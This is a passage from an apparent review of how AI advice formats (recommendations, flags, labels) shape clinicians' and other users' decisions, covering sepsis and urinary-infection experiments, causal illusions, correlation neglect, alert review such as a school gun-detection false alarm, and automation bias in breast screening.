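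Others ended up near the recommendation without accepting it, which Sivaraman and colleagues call *advice adaptation*. In their account, a physician sees a recommendation that differs from her own plan, reconsiders the patient and moves part of the way towards the recommendation. To look for this, they arranged the plans on a grid, with fluids along one side and vasopressors along the other. They called a plan "adjacent" if it matched the recommendation for one treatment and was one step away for the other.

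When the advice was poor, physicians who saw it chose adjacent plans in 38.8% of decisions, compared with 25.5% for physicians without advice. When the advice was good, those who saw it chose adjacent plans less often than those without it (21.3% compared with 48.7%). The increase under poor advice was not significant (p = 0.09), but it differed significantly from the decrease under good advice. Under poor advice, adjacent plans were also far more likely to be optimal than plans further away.

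One of the patients, whom the researchers call Margaret Kim, has a kidney infection and a blood pressure of 71/53 after a litre of fluid. The share of physicians who chose to start a vasopressor only if fluid did not help was 24 percentage points higher when the recommendation was on the screen. The software could not have recommended this plan, because none of its 12 plans was conditional.

Some of the same researchers had already seen clinicians treat advice this way. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while treating real cases with an earlier system. Some ignored all its recommendations, some accepted part of every one, and some accepted or rejected each as a whole. Others "negotiated", following some parts of a recommendation and changing or delaying others. The 2026 trial adds evidence about the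 quality of the resulting decisions.

That evidence is limited because the researchers added the grid analysis after collecting the data, to explain their main result, and it covers only six cases. In those cases, a good plan was often one step away from a poor recommendation. If the software had been badly wrong, moving towards its plan would probably have made the decision worse. There is also little evidence about what physicians were thinking. Only seven wrote that the advice had made them think harder or reassess the patient, and five of these had seen the single recommendation.

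The longer lists did not have the same benefit. Physicians who saw options to consider chose a listed plan in 38.5% of decisions, compared with 15.6% without advice, and the increase did not differ significantly between good and poor lists. When the options to avoid included a good plan, physicians chose it in 4.1% of decisions, down from 15.5%. Sivaraman and colleagues had not expected this. Earlier research on less prescriptive advice, including *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, a randomised trial with 402 doctors, had suggested that it would make physicians choose independently.

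Some physicians were frustrated when the options to consider conflicted but had similar confidence. This complaint matters for design because some researchers want to create such conflict deliberately. In *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza propose showing a doctor two competing diagnoses, each with a persuasive argument, so that she has to judge between them. They were still collecting data when they described the idea, so it is not yet tested.

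### Why clinicians want clear advice and fear the record

Many clinicians ask for recommendations. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, designed a display for teams that treat badly injured children and must quickly decide whether a child needs a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Of the 19 physicians they surveyed, 17 wanted the display to recommend interventions and 15 wanted it to give the patient's probability of needing one. Only three wanted to know how well the model performed. One physician said in an interview that a "medium risk" label would only raise the question of whether the treatment was recommended.

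Physicians in the same interviews feared legal consequences if they disagreed with a recommendation, especially if the hospital stored it in the patient's record. In a later experiment, participants said that overriding the system could make colleagues distrust them, and a surgical resident expected to be more afraid of contradicting it as a junior trainee. These fears could make a recommendation almost a directive, even if its wording leaves the decision open. Doctors can blame the software if they follow bad advice, but rejecting good advice leaves a written record. Mastrianni and colleagues therefore want hospitals to set clear policies on responsibility and legal protection when they adopt such tools.

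Their experiment doesn't settle whether to give recommendations, because it doesn't show that the recommendations themselves helped. Thirty-five surgeons, physicians and other providers judged 12 simulated cases under time pressure. In some cases they had no AI. In others they saw a display that organised the patient's findings and highlighted abnormal ones, either alone or with recommendations at the end. The researchers deliberately made a quarter of the recommendations wrong. Participants were more accurate with the findings and recommendations than with no AI (odds ratio 1.80, p = 0.01), but not significantly more accurate than with the findings alone (p = 0.15).

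Participants chose most of their final answers before the recommendation appeared, which is another reason for doubt. Of these early answers, 64% were right when a recommendation was due to follow and 55% when participants would see only the findings, although the two displays were the same up to that point. Something other than the recommendation, perhaps a difference between the cases, probably contributed to the gap. Participants saw a correct recommendation in 203 decisions and then changed a wrong answer to a right one in only 15. They saw an incorrect recommendation in 71 decisions and then switched to a wrong answer in only two.

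### Whose values a decision reflects

*Owning Decisions* (Zeiser, 2024) raises a philosophical counterpart to the physicians' worry about authority. It separates two questions about responsibility: who should take the blame for a decision (*accountability*) and whose values the decision expresses (*attributability*). A hospital can settle accountability by naming the responsible doctor, but this does not settle attributability.

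Zeiser describes a recruiter, Susan, who uses software to rank job applicants. If she read every application herself, her choice would reflect how she weighs experience against specialist skills or team spirit. The software weighs them too, but she cannot fully see how. If she follows its ranking without understanding and endorsing those weights, her decision partly expresses values that are not hers. Zeiser calls this an *attributability gap*. It can arise even if the software makes no factual mistake and Susan accepts full blame for the outcome.

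A recommendation leaves the most room for such a gap, because it assumes an aim and a view about which side effects are acceptable. The sepsis software recommends the plan with the lowest risk of death in hospital. One of the six patients, Mahesh Patel, has pancreatic cancer that has spread to his liver. He has refused resuscitation and intubation but otherwise wants aggressive treatment so that he can go home to his family. He might prefer a plan that gives him a better chance of getting home, even at a slightly higher risk of dying in hospital, but the recommendation does not take that preference into account.

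A flag leaves the action to the user. If software reports that a mole may be cancerous, the doctor and patient can still decide whether to remove it or watch it. But Zeiser objects that descriptive output is not value-free either. Developers choose what the model should detect, how to collect and sort the data, and whether the model should meet some standard of fairness. On the crisis line, someone has to decide what counts as violence and how much risk is enough for a "risk of violence" flag, but the person taking the call sees only the flag. A low threshold would send the police to more men who are merely ill, and a high one would expose more ambulance crews to danger.

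One reply is that everyone depends on other people's judgements. A doctor who orders a blood test hasn't chosen its cut-off, and nobody thinks the treatment decision is any less hers. Zeiser accepts that such dependence is unavoidable and treats attributability as a matter of degree. But developers of machine-learning systems often make these choices by intuition, without a formal method that a user could inspect.

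The two formats still differ despite this objection, because a flag leaves one large value judgement to the user. But removing "you should" from the screen is not enough to remove the values built into the system. Zeiser proposes making those values clear enough for users to endorse, or letting users adjust them. For a flag, a hospital could state the threshold with its expected misses and false alarms, and let the department that responds to the alerts choose the threshold.

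### Why the two experiments came out differently

In both experiments, people moved towards an action when the software recommended it. The experiments tested different alternatives to a recommendation, with a list of options in the sepsis trial and a flag on the crisis line. The main unanswered question is why following a recommendation did harm on the crisis line but apparently not in the sepsis cases.

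The range of choices is the most convincing explanation. Participants on the crisis line could only send medical help or call the police, so they couldn't adapt the advice, and anyone influenced by a wrong recommendation made the wrong decision. Sepsis physicians had at least 14 plans to choose from and could use a poor recommendation as a starting point. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by trying the same formats on both kinds of task.

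The choice may also depend on the purpose of the prediction. *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* finds that clinicians use predictions that a patient is deteriorating to form and check ideas about what is wrong. A flag suits this purpose because the right action depends on a diagnosis that nobody has made yet. The paper contrasts this with a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery, whose developers recommended more directive output. There the main task is to prescribe a preventive drug in time, so naming the drug saves a step.

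Evidence from real practice is scarce. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* notes that researchers generally expect recommendations to change decisions more than probabilities alone, but had rarely compared the two directly for the same model in the same setting. It compares them using two successive studies in a Dutch anaesthesia department, the first with 79 physicians and over 12,000 patients. This is weaker evidence than randomising the format within one study would provide, because other things in the department may have changed between the two studies.

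Expertise may also have helped the sepsis physicians tell which part of a recommendation was wrong, since more than three-quarters of them rated themselves as experts in treating sepsis. The clinicians on the crisis line were nearly as easily swayed as the non-experts, but choosing between an ambulance and the police is not a typical clinical decision, so their results are weak evidence of how specialists respond within their own field. Neither experiment compared specialists with beginners on a specialist task.

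The quality of the advice matters in a way that a little algebra makes clear. Suppose users can only accept or reject the advice, and rejecting wrong advice leads to the right decision. Let p be the share of advice that is right, r the share of right advice that users follow, and w the share of wrong advice that they follow. Then

share of right decisions = p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − w).

If a more forceful format raises both r and w by the same amount d, the share of right decisions changes by

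p × d − (1 − p) × d = d × (2p − 1).

If a format makes people follow right and wrong advice more often by the same amount, they make more right decisions when more than half of the advice is right and fewer when less than half is. A forceful format can therefore improve results without helping anyone tell good advice from bad. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a pattern of this kind across four ways of presenting advice that was right 75% of the time. In one condition, participants followed 67.8% of the right advice and rejected 43.8% of the wrong advice. In another, they followed 77.4% of the right advice but rejected only 35.4% of the wrong advice. Weighting these rates by how often the advice was right gives about 62% right decisions in the first condition and 67% in the second, although participants in the second caught fewer mistakes.

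The formula treats all errors as equally bad, which is rarely true in medicine. For an alert that recommends treatment, p is the PPV. Getting staff to follow more of these alerts does good overall only if

PPV × benefit of treating a true case > (1 − PPV) × harm of treating a false one.

The benefit has to be at least 2.8 times the harm at the PPV of 26% that Wong and colleagues measured in Oregon, and more than seven times the harm at the 12% found in Michigan. An alert that recommends examining the patient could easily meet this condition, because an unnecessary examination does little harm, but one that recommends antibiotics might not.

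The remaining explanation is mental effort. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that physicians who saw a single recommendation were free to think about the patient, while those who saw lists had to work out what the software meant. Eight physicians complained that the advice added to their burden, and none of them had seen the single recommendation. But usability ratings did not differ significantly between the formats, and the researchers did not measure effort directly. Effort may help explain why the lists did worse than the recommendation, but it does not explain the crisis line results well, because both formats there were a single short sentence.

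### A conditional rule for designers

A designer can combine these findings into a rule, starting with what the evidence supports and then considering the choices open to the user.

| Situation | Output to try first | Support for this choice |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence concerns only the patient's condition, not the effect of an action. | A flag with its threshold and PPV | Follows from what a recommendation claims |
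| The user has an all-or-nothing choice, and the advice is often wrong or may be biased against a group. | A flag | One experiment, by Adam and colleagues. Flags may also lead users to ignore good advice. |
| The evidence supports an action, and specialists can adjust the plan and have time to reassess the patient. | One recommendation, worded as something to consider | One trial, by Sivaraman and colleagues, with no significant gain over unaided physicians in its main analysis |
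| Several actions are about equally good, and the choice depends on the patient's wishes. | A short list that says what distinguishes the options | An argument from values. The sepsis trial found no benefit from lists. |
| The action is urgent, cheap and nearly always right after an alert. | One recommendation | The break-even calculation above |

A hospital may need more than one of these formats. A sepsis score on a general ward supports a flag, or at most a recommendation to examine the patient. Advice on fluids and vasopressors in intensive care comes later and goes to specialists, and it could be a recommendation if there is good evidence for the treatment. Combining the two into "Sepsis detected: start treatment" would recommend treatment based on a score that does not estimate whether the treatment would help.

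A designer who chooses a recommendation should also make it easy to change. A single "accept" button beside a treatment plan reduces 14 choices to two and prevents the physician from adapting the plan. A form could instead let her keep the fluids but change the vasopressor. It could also record her reason for the change, which would show a clinical judgement and not just a rejected recommendation. The choice of format may also affect whether regulators treat the software as a medical device.

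The hospital should then compare the chosen format with no AI, as well as with the other formats. In the sepsis trial, physicians who saw the single recommendation did much better than the software's own advice, but the trial did not show whether they would have done just as well without seeing it.

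## How a label changes what users believe about causes

Some software sorts patients into lasting groups, such as those likely or unlikely to respond to a drug, whereas a sepsis alert concerns one patient over a few hours or days. Here, a *label* means such a category as shown to users, not the training label that a model learns to reproduce. "Likely to respond" is a causal claim because it concerns what the drug will do for the patient. A doctor who uses the label also sees how her patients fare, so in principle she could discover that it is wrong. In two experiments with a wrong label, most physicians did not discover the error. Physicians in a Danish experiment made the opposite mistake and gave an AI prediction less weight than its accuracy justified.

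### Sixty patients with a wrong label

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, recruited physicians through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Each physician imagined treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. She read that an AI had classified every patient as highly or "lowly" sensitive to the drug, meaning more or less likely to improve with it. She then saw 60 patients in random order, 30 with each label. She knew only a patient's label when she decided whether to give the drug, and the screen immediately showed whether the patient had healed.

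The labels were meaningless because both groups responded to the drug in the same way. In one experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered if they got the drug and 20% recovered if they didn't. In the other, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect. After the last patient, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 (completely ineffective) through 50 (moderately effective) to 100 (completely effective).

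The correct rating depends on the *contingency* between the drug and recovery, which is how much more often patients recover with the drug than without it. *Base-rate expectations modulate the causal illusion* (Blanco and Matute, 2019) calculates it from four counts.

| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | a | b |
| Untreated | c | d |

The measure, called ΔP ("delta P"), is the difference between two recovery rates:

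ΔP = P(recovery | treated) − P(recovery | untreated) = a/(a + b) − c/(c + d).

For the drug that worked, ΔP = 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50, so the correct rating was 50 for both groups. For the useless drug, ΔP = 0.70 − 0.70 = 0, so the correct rating was 0.

ΔP measures a drug's effect only if the treated and untreated patients are otherwise alike. A randomised trial makes them alike, as *When Success Is Not Enough* points out, and so did the computer program in these experiments. In hospital records, the two groups usually differ in other ways. The pneumonia records made asthma look protective, and a ΔP calculated from them would have been just as misleading.

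| | "Highly sensitive" | "Lowly sensitive" | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Working drug: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

All four differences between the labels were statistically significant. With the working drug, the label harmed the patients who missed treatment. At these treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 "lowly sensitive" ones.

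Physicians developed a *causal illusion* about the useless drug, the belief that one event causes another when the evidence shows no causal link. Patients recovered just as often without the drug, but on average physicians rated it close to moderately effective for "lowly sensitive" patients and well above that for "highly sensitive" ones.

The ratings hardly differ between the two experiments, even though one drug worked and the other did nothing. Patients' outcomes differed only in how often they recovered without treatment, and physicians seem to have largely ignored this difference. Their ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered in both experiments. Some physicians may have thought they were being asked for that percentage, since the scale did not mention untreated patients. This would make the illusion look larger than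 it was, but it would not explain why they gave a lower rating for "lowly sensitive" patients, who recovered just as often when treated.

### How the label sustains itself

A physician can keep believing a wrong label after seeing evidence because the label influences which evidence the physician collects. The useless drug is the clearest example. The table converts the average treatment rates into numbers of patients, rounded to the nearest whole number.

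| | 30 "highly sensitive" patients | 30 "lowly sensitive" patients |
|---|---|---|
| Treated and recovered | 16 | 8 |
| Treated, did not recover | 7 | 3 |
| Untreated and recovered | 5 | 13 |
| Untreated, did not recover | 2 | 6 |

The label first affects whom the physician treats. She expects the drug to help "highly sensitive" patients, so she treats 23 of them and only 11 of the others. Advance information about a drug can have a similar effect without any label. In *Previous knowledge can induce an illusion of causality through actively biasing behavior*, some participants read beforehand that eight of ten patients who took a drug had recovered, and others read the same about patients who had not taken it. This information changed how participants used the drug, which produced an illusion of causality.

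Treatment then determines which outcomes the physician sees. In the "highly sensitive" group, she sees 16 patients recover after taking the drug and has only seven untreated patients for comparison. In the other group, she sees eight patients recover after treatment and has 19 untreated patients, most of whom recover without the drug.

Finally, she credits the drug with the recoveries. She has seen twice as many successes among "highly sensitive" patients, so the label seems right and gives her a reason to treat the next patient who has it. She could have caught the mistake by comparing recovery rates, which were about 70% in every group, treated or untreated. The mistake is easier to make when recoveries are common. Blanco and Matute describe an *outcome-density bias*, in which people see a stronger causal link when the outcome is frequent, even if the supposed cause has no effect on it.

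The physicians' results fit this account but don't prove it. Physicians who gave more doses of the useless drug to "lowly sensitive" patients also rated it as more effective for those patients (a correlation of 0.57). This could be because treating more patients strengthened their belief in the drug, or because physicians who already believed in it used it more.

Earlier experiments with lay people give better evidence because the experimenters influenced how often participants gave treatment. In *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2025) randomly assigned participants a tight or a generous drug budget, both large enough to treat every patient. People with the tight budget gave fewer doses to patients with the less promising label and rated the drug as less effective for those patients. The number of doses statistically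 accounted for the budget's effect on the ratings.

The label also changed beliefs more directly. When the drug worked, participants with the generous budget treated both groups at similar rates, but they still rated the drug as more effective for "highly sensitive" patients. So requiring hospital staff to treat both groups equally might not get rid of the false belief.

Real outcomes are often less clear than "healed" or "not healed", which could make the problem worse. *Interpretation of ambiguous trials along with reasoning strategy* describes an experiment in which some pictures of a patient's tissue showed equal numbers of healthy and diseased cells. People who tended to interpret these pictures as recoveries rated a useless treatment as more effective. A doctor who expects a "highly sensitive" patient to improve might likewise interpret an unclear result as a recovery, although nobody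 tested this with labels.

Information about untreated patients may help people judge a drug's effect more accurately. Blanco and Matute asked 65 people to rate how strongly a chemical caused mutations in alien eggs. The chemical had no effect, so the correct rating was 0. Some people had first seen 20 untreated eggs, 14 of which developed the mutation. They still overrated the chemical, but by less, giving it an average of 33 compared with 51 among people who hadn't seen those eggs. A hospital could tell staff how many patients usually recover without a drug.

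### How much the physicians could have learned

Unlike in a clinic, the physicians had no patient histories or test results and could only choose whether to treat. They also could not use their medical knowledge to check the label, because the disease and the drug were fictitious. Vinas and colleagues relied on participants to say truthfully that they were doctors, although they asked about this as well as using Prolific's filter.

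Neither experiment included a group without labels, so it is unclear which ratings the labels changed. In the experiment with the working drug, the average rating for "lowly sensitive" patients was almost exactly right. The labels may have only inflated the other rating. But physicians might also have overrated the drug for everyone if they had seen no labels, in which case the "lowly sensitive" label lowered the rating for those patients.

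It is also unclear whether the label's AI source mattered. The lay participants in 2025 made similar mistakes with similar labels that were not attributed to an AI. Among the physicians who tested the working drug, neither general attitudes to AI nor the perceived reliability of this AI predicted how often they gave the drug. These physicians may have trusted the label simply because it was a classification.

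Vinas and colleagues accept that following the label may have been reasonable at first. Doctors learn to work within established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and nobody told these physicians that this one was experimental. But the researchers argue that the recovery rates should at least have changed the physicians' ratings.

A rough calculation partly supports the physicians' ratings. With the working drug, the average physician treated about 27 "highly sensitive" and 17 "lowly sensitive" patients. Even if exactly 70% of each group recovered, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 28 percentage points. A physician who began by believing the label had therefore seen too few patients to rule out a fairly large difference between the groups. The ratings of the useless drug are harder to justify. For "highly sensitive" patients, the average rating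 was 67.6, but the margin of error around a ΔP of zero is about 40 points.

### One result, from an AI tool or a dipstick

Physicians who know the disease and have another test may treat an AI output quite differently. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) asked 372 primary care physicians from more than a fifth of Denmark's clinics about suspected urinary tract infections. Their discussion paper, *AI adoption by human experts*, has not been peer reviewed. A urine culture can confirm a bacterial infection but takes two to four days, and the physician has to decide about antibiotics before then. In the meantime, many use a dipstick, a test strip that detects signs of white blood cells in the urine.

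Each physician read six descriptions of women with symptoms and estimated each woman's chance of having an infection. The physician then saw a positive or negative result and gave a new estimate. The result came from a dipstick test for 193 physicians and, for the other 179, from a hypothetical, clinically approved AI tool that predicted the culture result from the patient's records and a dipstick test. Huang and colleagues told both groups that the test or tool they were given had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%.

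A dipstick result changed the physicians' estimates by 18.5 percentage points on average. The AI result changed them by 7.6 points, or 41%, less. Much of this difference came from physicians who hardly used the AI result. In the AI group, 34% changed their estimate by less than three points in at least four of the six cases, compared with 7% in the dipstick group.

The physicians who ignored the AI prescribed antibiotics much as the others did, but they tended to work in clinics that used less technology. In their comments, they more often said they distrusted the tool or complained that they couldn't see how it worked. Physicians who used it more often mentioned its accuracy or the extra data it drew on. None of them mentioned legal liability, which worried the American trauma physicians in the study by Mastrianni and colleagues. Danish patients can get compensation for medical injuries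 without anyone blaming an individual doctor, which may explain the difference.

Huang and colleagues considered whether the physicians thought the dipstick was more accurate than stated. On average, the physicians thought it was slightly less accurate, and those who underestimated it discounted the AI too.

Some discounting may still have been justified. A physician should give two equally accurate signals equal weight only if both add the same amount to what the physician already knows. The AI tool used the patient's records, and the physician had already considered the patient's age, other illnesses and prescriptions when making the first estimate. But the descriptions contained very little history, so this overlap probably explains only a small part of the gap.

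### Why a negative result should count for more

Physicians who used the AI tool made a subtler mistake with its negative results. A positive and a negative result from the same test are often not equally informative. Chernaya, Søborg and Midttun (2021), in *Validity of the urinary dipstick test*, cite evidence that 40% to 60% of women in emergency departments have a urinary tract infection, so 50% is a plausible starting point. In their own sample of 500 emergency patients, Chernaya and colleagues found that the dipstick had a sensitivity of about 81% and a specificity of 58%. Bayes' rule gives the chance of infection after each result:

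- After a positive result: (0.81 × 0.50) / (0.81 × 0.50 + 0.42 × 0.50) = 66%
- After a negative result: (0.19 × 0.50) / (0.19 × 0.50 + 0.58 × 0.50) = 25%

A positive result raises the chance of infection by 16 points, and a negative one lowers it by 25. The negative result changes it more because the test rarely misses an infection but often comes back positive when there isn't one. The rounded figures that Huang and colleagues gave the physicians lead to almost the same answers, 67% and 25%.

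To measure how much weight physicians gave each result, Huang and colleagues used the odds of infection. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by a *likelihood ratio*, which shows how much more common a result is among infected patients than among uninfected ones:

- Positive result: 0.80 / (1 − 0.60) = 2
- Negative result: (1 − 0.80) / 0.60 = 1/3

If the physician starts at 50%, her odds are 1. Her new odds are then the likelihood ratio raised to the power β, where β is the weight she gives the result. A β of 1 matches Bayes' rule, and a β of 0 means she ignores the result. The table applies the estimated weights to this starting point.

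| | β for positive, negative | Chance after a positive result | Chance after a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 1, 1 | 67% | 25% |
| Dipstick, all physicians | 1.07, 1.12 | 68% | 23% |
| AI tool, all physicians | 0.87, 0.55 | 65% | 35% |
| AI tool, only those who used it | 1.26, 0.77 | 71% | 30% |

Physicians interpreted the dipstick almost perfectly. With the AI tool, even those who used it shifted their estimates by about 20 points in either direction, as if positive and negative results were equally informative. Huang and colleagues think this is because medical training teaches rules for familiar tests. Danish doctors learn that the white-cell dipstick is good for ruling out an infection, and they can apply that rule without calculation. They had no such rule for the AI tool, and its sensitivity and specificity alone weren't enough for them to work one out.

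This mistake could lead to unnecessary antibiotics. Among physicians who had planned to prescribe them, about 40% changed their minds after a negative dipstick result. The share was 15 percentage points lower after a negative result from the AI tool (p = 0.037). After a negative result, physicians ultimately prescribed antibiotics for about 14% of patients in the dipstick group and about four percentage points more in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The patients were hypothetical, so the experiment can't show which prescriptions were wrong.

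Huang and colleagues suggest setting an AI tool's threshold so that its sensitivity and specificity are equal. Users who give positive and negative results equal weight would then be right to do so. But a hospital may have good reason to accept more false alarms to miss fewer infections. It could keep its preferred threshold and teach staff a simple rule, such as "a negative result counts for more than a positive one".

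### Counting the same evidence twice

The physicians then judged three more patients using both the AI tool and a dipstick, and the two always agreed. About half of the physicians learned that the tool had already used the dipstick result in its prediction, so the dipstick added little or nothing. The others learned that it had not, so the dipstick gave them new evidence.

Overlap between two results should affect how confident users are in a diagnosis. Suppose the chance of infection is 50% before testing, and the AI and dipstick results are both positive, with likelihood ratios of 2 and 1.4. If the results are independent, we multiply the ratios to get 2.8, which raises the chance to 74%. If the AI prediction already includes all the information from the dipstick, we use only the AI's ratio of 2, which raises the chance to 67%.

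The physicians changed their estimates by almost the same amount in both situations. The difference was 0.2 percentage points, whereas applying Bayes' rule to their own starting estimates would have produced a difference of 7.3 points. This error, treating overlapping evidence as if it were independent, is called *correlation neglect*. A reminder on every decision screen that the AI prediction included the dipstick result did not prevent it.

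Double counting may also have increased prescribing. Huang and colleagues found that, for patients with the same mild symptoms, physicians prescribed antibiotics in about 8% of cases after seeing only a positive AI result. The rate was 8.4 percentage points higher when they also saw the positive dipstick result that the AI had already used. This comparison involved only 80 physicians, who always saw the AI result alone first, so the order of the tasks might explain some of the increase. In the randomised comparison, prescribing did not differ significantly between overlapping and independent results, which is consistent with correlation neglect because independent results should have had more influence.

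More than three-quarters of the physicians nevertheless considered it important to see the dipstick result separately. Hiding it would prevent double counting but make the tool harder to check. The same dilemma could arise with feature attributions, which show the inputs behind a score. A doctor who sees a fast heart rate both at the bedside and in the attribution chart might count it twice.

Sepsis alerts can make the reasoning even more circular. The first version of Epic's model counted antibiotic orders, so a doctor who suspected sepsis could order an antibiotic, see the score rise and feel more certain, even though her own suspicion had partly caused the rise. Participants in the Danish experiment did not face this situation, but they made a similar mistake.

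### Why one study found too much trust and the other too much doubt

The two studies compared physicians' beliefs with different standards, which is why they seem to disagree about whether physicians trust AI too much. Vinas and colleagues gave physicians a worthless label, so any weight the physicians gave it was too much. Huang and colleagues gave them a moderately useful result and compared their response with the response to an equally accurate dipstick test. A physician who always gave AI outputs half the weight she gave familiar tests would look too trusting in the first study and too doubtful in the second.

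This could account for the whole contradiction, but the physicians' situations also differed in ways that probably affected their trust. The Danish physicians knew the disease well and had estimated the risk before they saw the AI result, so they could set the tool aside and still make a sensible decision. The physicians treating the fictitious disease could not have distinguished one patient from another without the label, so they had no better-informed judgement of their own to give up by deferring to it.

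The two studies also gave participants different information about accuracy. Huang and colleagues told the physicians that their tool correctly identified only 60% of uninfected patients, which gave them a reason to doubt it. Vinas and colleagues gave no accuracy figures and suspect that their participants assumed the label had been properly tested. A label without an error rate could seem more certain than a result with one.

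Experience might not give either group of physicians a more accurate view. The Danish physicians received no feedback, and Huang and colleagues cite early evidence that radiologists reject AI information less often once they have used it for a while. But the physicians with the false labels received feedback on all 60 patients, and most still believed the labels. Feedback is more likely to help when physicians receive it regardless of what they decide. If the sample is usable, a urine culture can confirm or refute a prediction of infection whether or not the physician prescribed an antibiotic. No equivalent test can show whether a drug made a particular patient better, because nobody sees what would have happened to that patient without it.

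## Placing a confirming step between alert and action

A urine culture can refute a prediction of infection, but it helps the patient only if someone orders it and the result arrives in time to change the treatment. Having a person review each alert may not give the same protection, depending on what the reviewer looks at and how her answer is used.

### What makes a check a confirmation

A check confirms an alert only if it uses evidence that the model did not use, can overturn the alert, and gives its result to whoever acts. A farmer's check of milk drawn from a flagged cow meets all three conditions. The sensor never measured the milk, normal milk is a reason not to treat, and the farmer decides whether to treat.

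New evidence matters because false alerts are the healthy cases that look most like sick ones in the model's data. A reviewer who sees only those data will probably notice the same resemblance. In the imaginary herd with 10 sick cows in 1,000, seven of the 106 alerts were correct. Suppose that examining the milk identifies 90% of sick cows and clears 95% of healthy ones, and that it works equally well on flagged cows. About six sick cows and five healthy ones would remain on the list, raising the PPV from 6.6% to about 56%. Checking the temperatures again would leave all 106 cows on the list and the PPV at 6.6%.

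A hospital can see from its own records how often reviewers overturn alerts. At a PPV of 12%, which the Michigan team found for Epic's first sepsis model, careful reviewers should reject about 88 of every 100 alerts. If they approve nearly all of them, the check isn't working, perhaps because reviewers lack time or evidence, or are afraid to contradict the software, as some of the trauma physicians were.

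### A cancelled alert that still brought the police

A false alarm at an American school shows what can happen when a check gives the right answer but not everyone receives it. Baltimore County, Maryland, uses Omnilert software to search images from about 7,000 school cameras for guns. On the evening of 20 October 2025, the software flagged a student outside Kenwood High School who had been eating a bag of crisps. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline.

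| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert issues the alert for review. |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two school safety managers and a police department official review the alert and cancel it. |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct. |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. |

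According to The Banner, a local news outlet, police pointed guns at the 16-year-old, handcuffed him and searched him. They found the crisp packet.

People had reviewed the alert twice by then. Omnilert's monitoring team looked at the image first and "verified" it because it closely resembled a gun, relying on the same resemblance that had misled the software. The team then sent the school district the image, a short video and the camera's location, and the district's reviewers cancelled the alert. The video may have given them the new evidence they needed.

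The cancellation should have ended the matter, because the district's procedure is to call the police only after its safety staff have validated an alert. But principals also receive the alerts "for awareness purposes". A district spokesperson first said that the principal had not known about the cancellation. Omnilert told the tabloid site TMZ that everyone who received the alert had been notified of the cancellation (*Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up*, 2026). Both accounts could be true if she received the cancellation message but did not read it. The report that reached the precinct described a person with a weapon rather than an alert awaiting review.

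Four teenagers sued in November 2026. The defendants include Omnilert, the school district and the county (Eberhart, 2026, *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held*). The teenagers allege in their complaint that school officials used the software with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (quoted in Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*). The district's timeline does describe a protocol, but the principal could bypass it by contacting the officer directly.

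The district has promised annual reminders about what the alerts mean, but changing who receives the alerts might work better. Charles County, which uses the same software, sends possible weapon alerts only to its security team. Its safety director told The Banner that the county had had no false positives, but he also described following up on flagged pupils who were playing with toy weapons, so his claim holds only if those alerts count as correct. When only the security team receives alerts, nobody else can step in if the team is slow. A district could keep principals informed by notifying them only after the review. It could also ask the precinct to check an alert's status with the reviewers before sending officers.

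### A face match and the witness who agrees with it

Face recognition shows why a check that seems separate may add little. Suppose a police force searches a million photographs for a thief's face, and the software wrongly matches one stranger in 100,000. The search would return about 10 innocent people, so even if the thief's photograph is in the collection, only about one match in 11 would be right. The force's policy might sensibly call each match a lead, meaning a reason to investigate someone, not an identification.

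An officer then shows a witness a set of photographs that includes one of the matched men, and the witness picks him out. The software chose this man because he looks like the thief, and the witness may have chosen him for the same reason. Counting the match and the identification as independent evidence is correlation neglect, the mistake the Danish physicians made with the dipstick. Phone records or fingerprints do not depend on the man's looks, and either might clear him. A policy that describes matches as leads would therefore be safer if it also specified the kind of evidence an officer needs before making an arrest.

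### Why people read a missing alert as an all-clear

A check that follows an alert cannot help a patient who gets no alert. In breast screening, software can mark suspicious regions on a mammogram, and a reader decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the software fails to mark a cancer. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI while the researchers tracked their eye movements. Six weeks later they read the same cases with a commercial AI tool, which marked every region with a suspicion score of at least 10 out of 100.

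The researchers deliberately chose many cases that the AI had got wrong. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and wrongly marked 14 of the 20 cases without cancer. Readers detected a median of 71% of the 14 missed cancers without the AI, but only 39% with it.

Readers also searched these images a little less, making 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye) per second instead of 0.47. A drop of only about 6% probably doesn't explain the whole fall in sensitivity. Some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

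An unmarked region scored below 10, but the reader cannot tell whether it scored nine or zero. In ordinary screening, most women have no cancer, so a reader who relaxes when she sees no marks will usually be right, and experience will encourage the habit. The habit does harm in the few cases where the AI misses a cancer that she could have caught.

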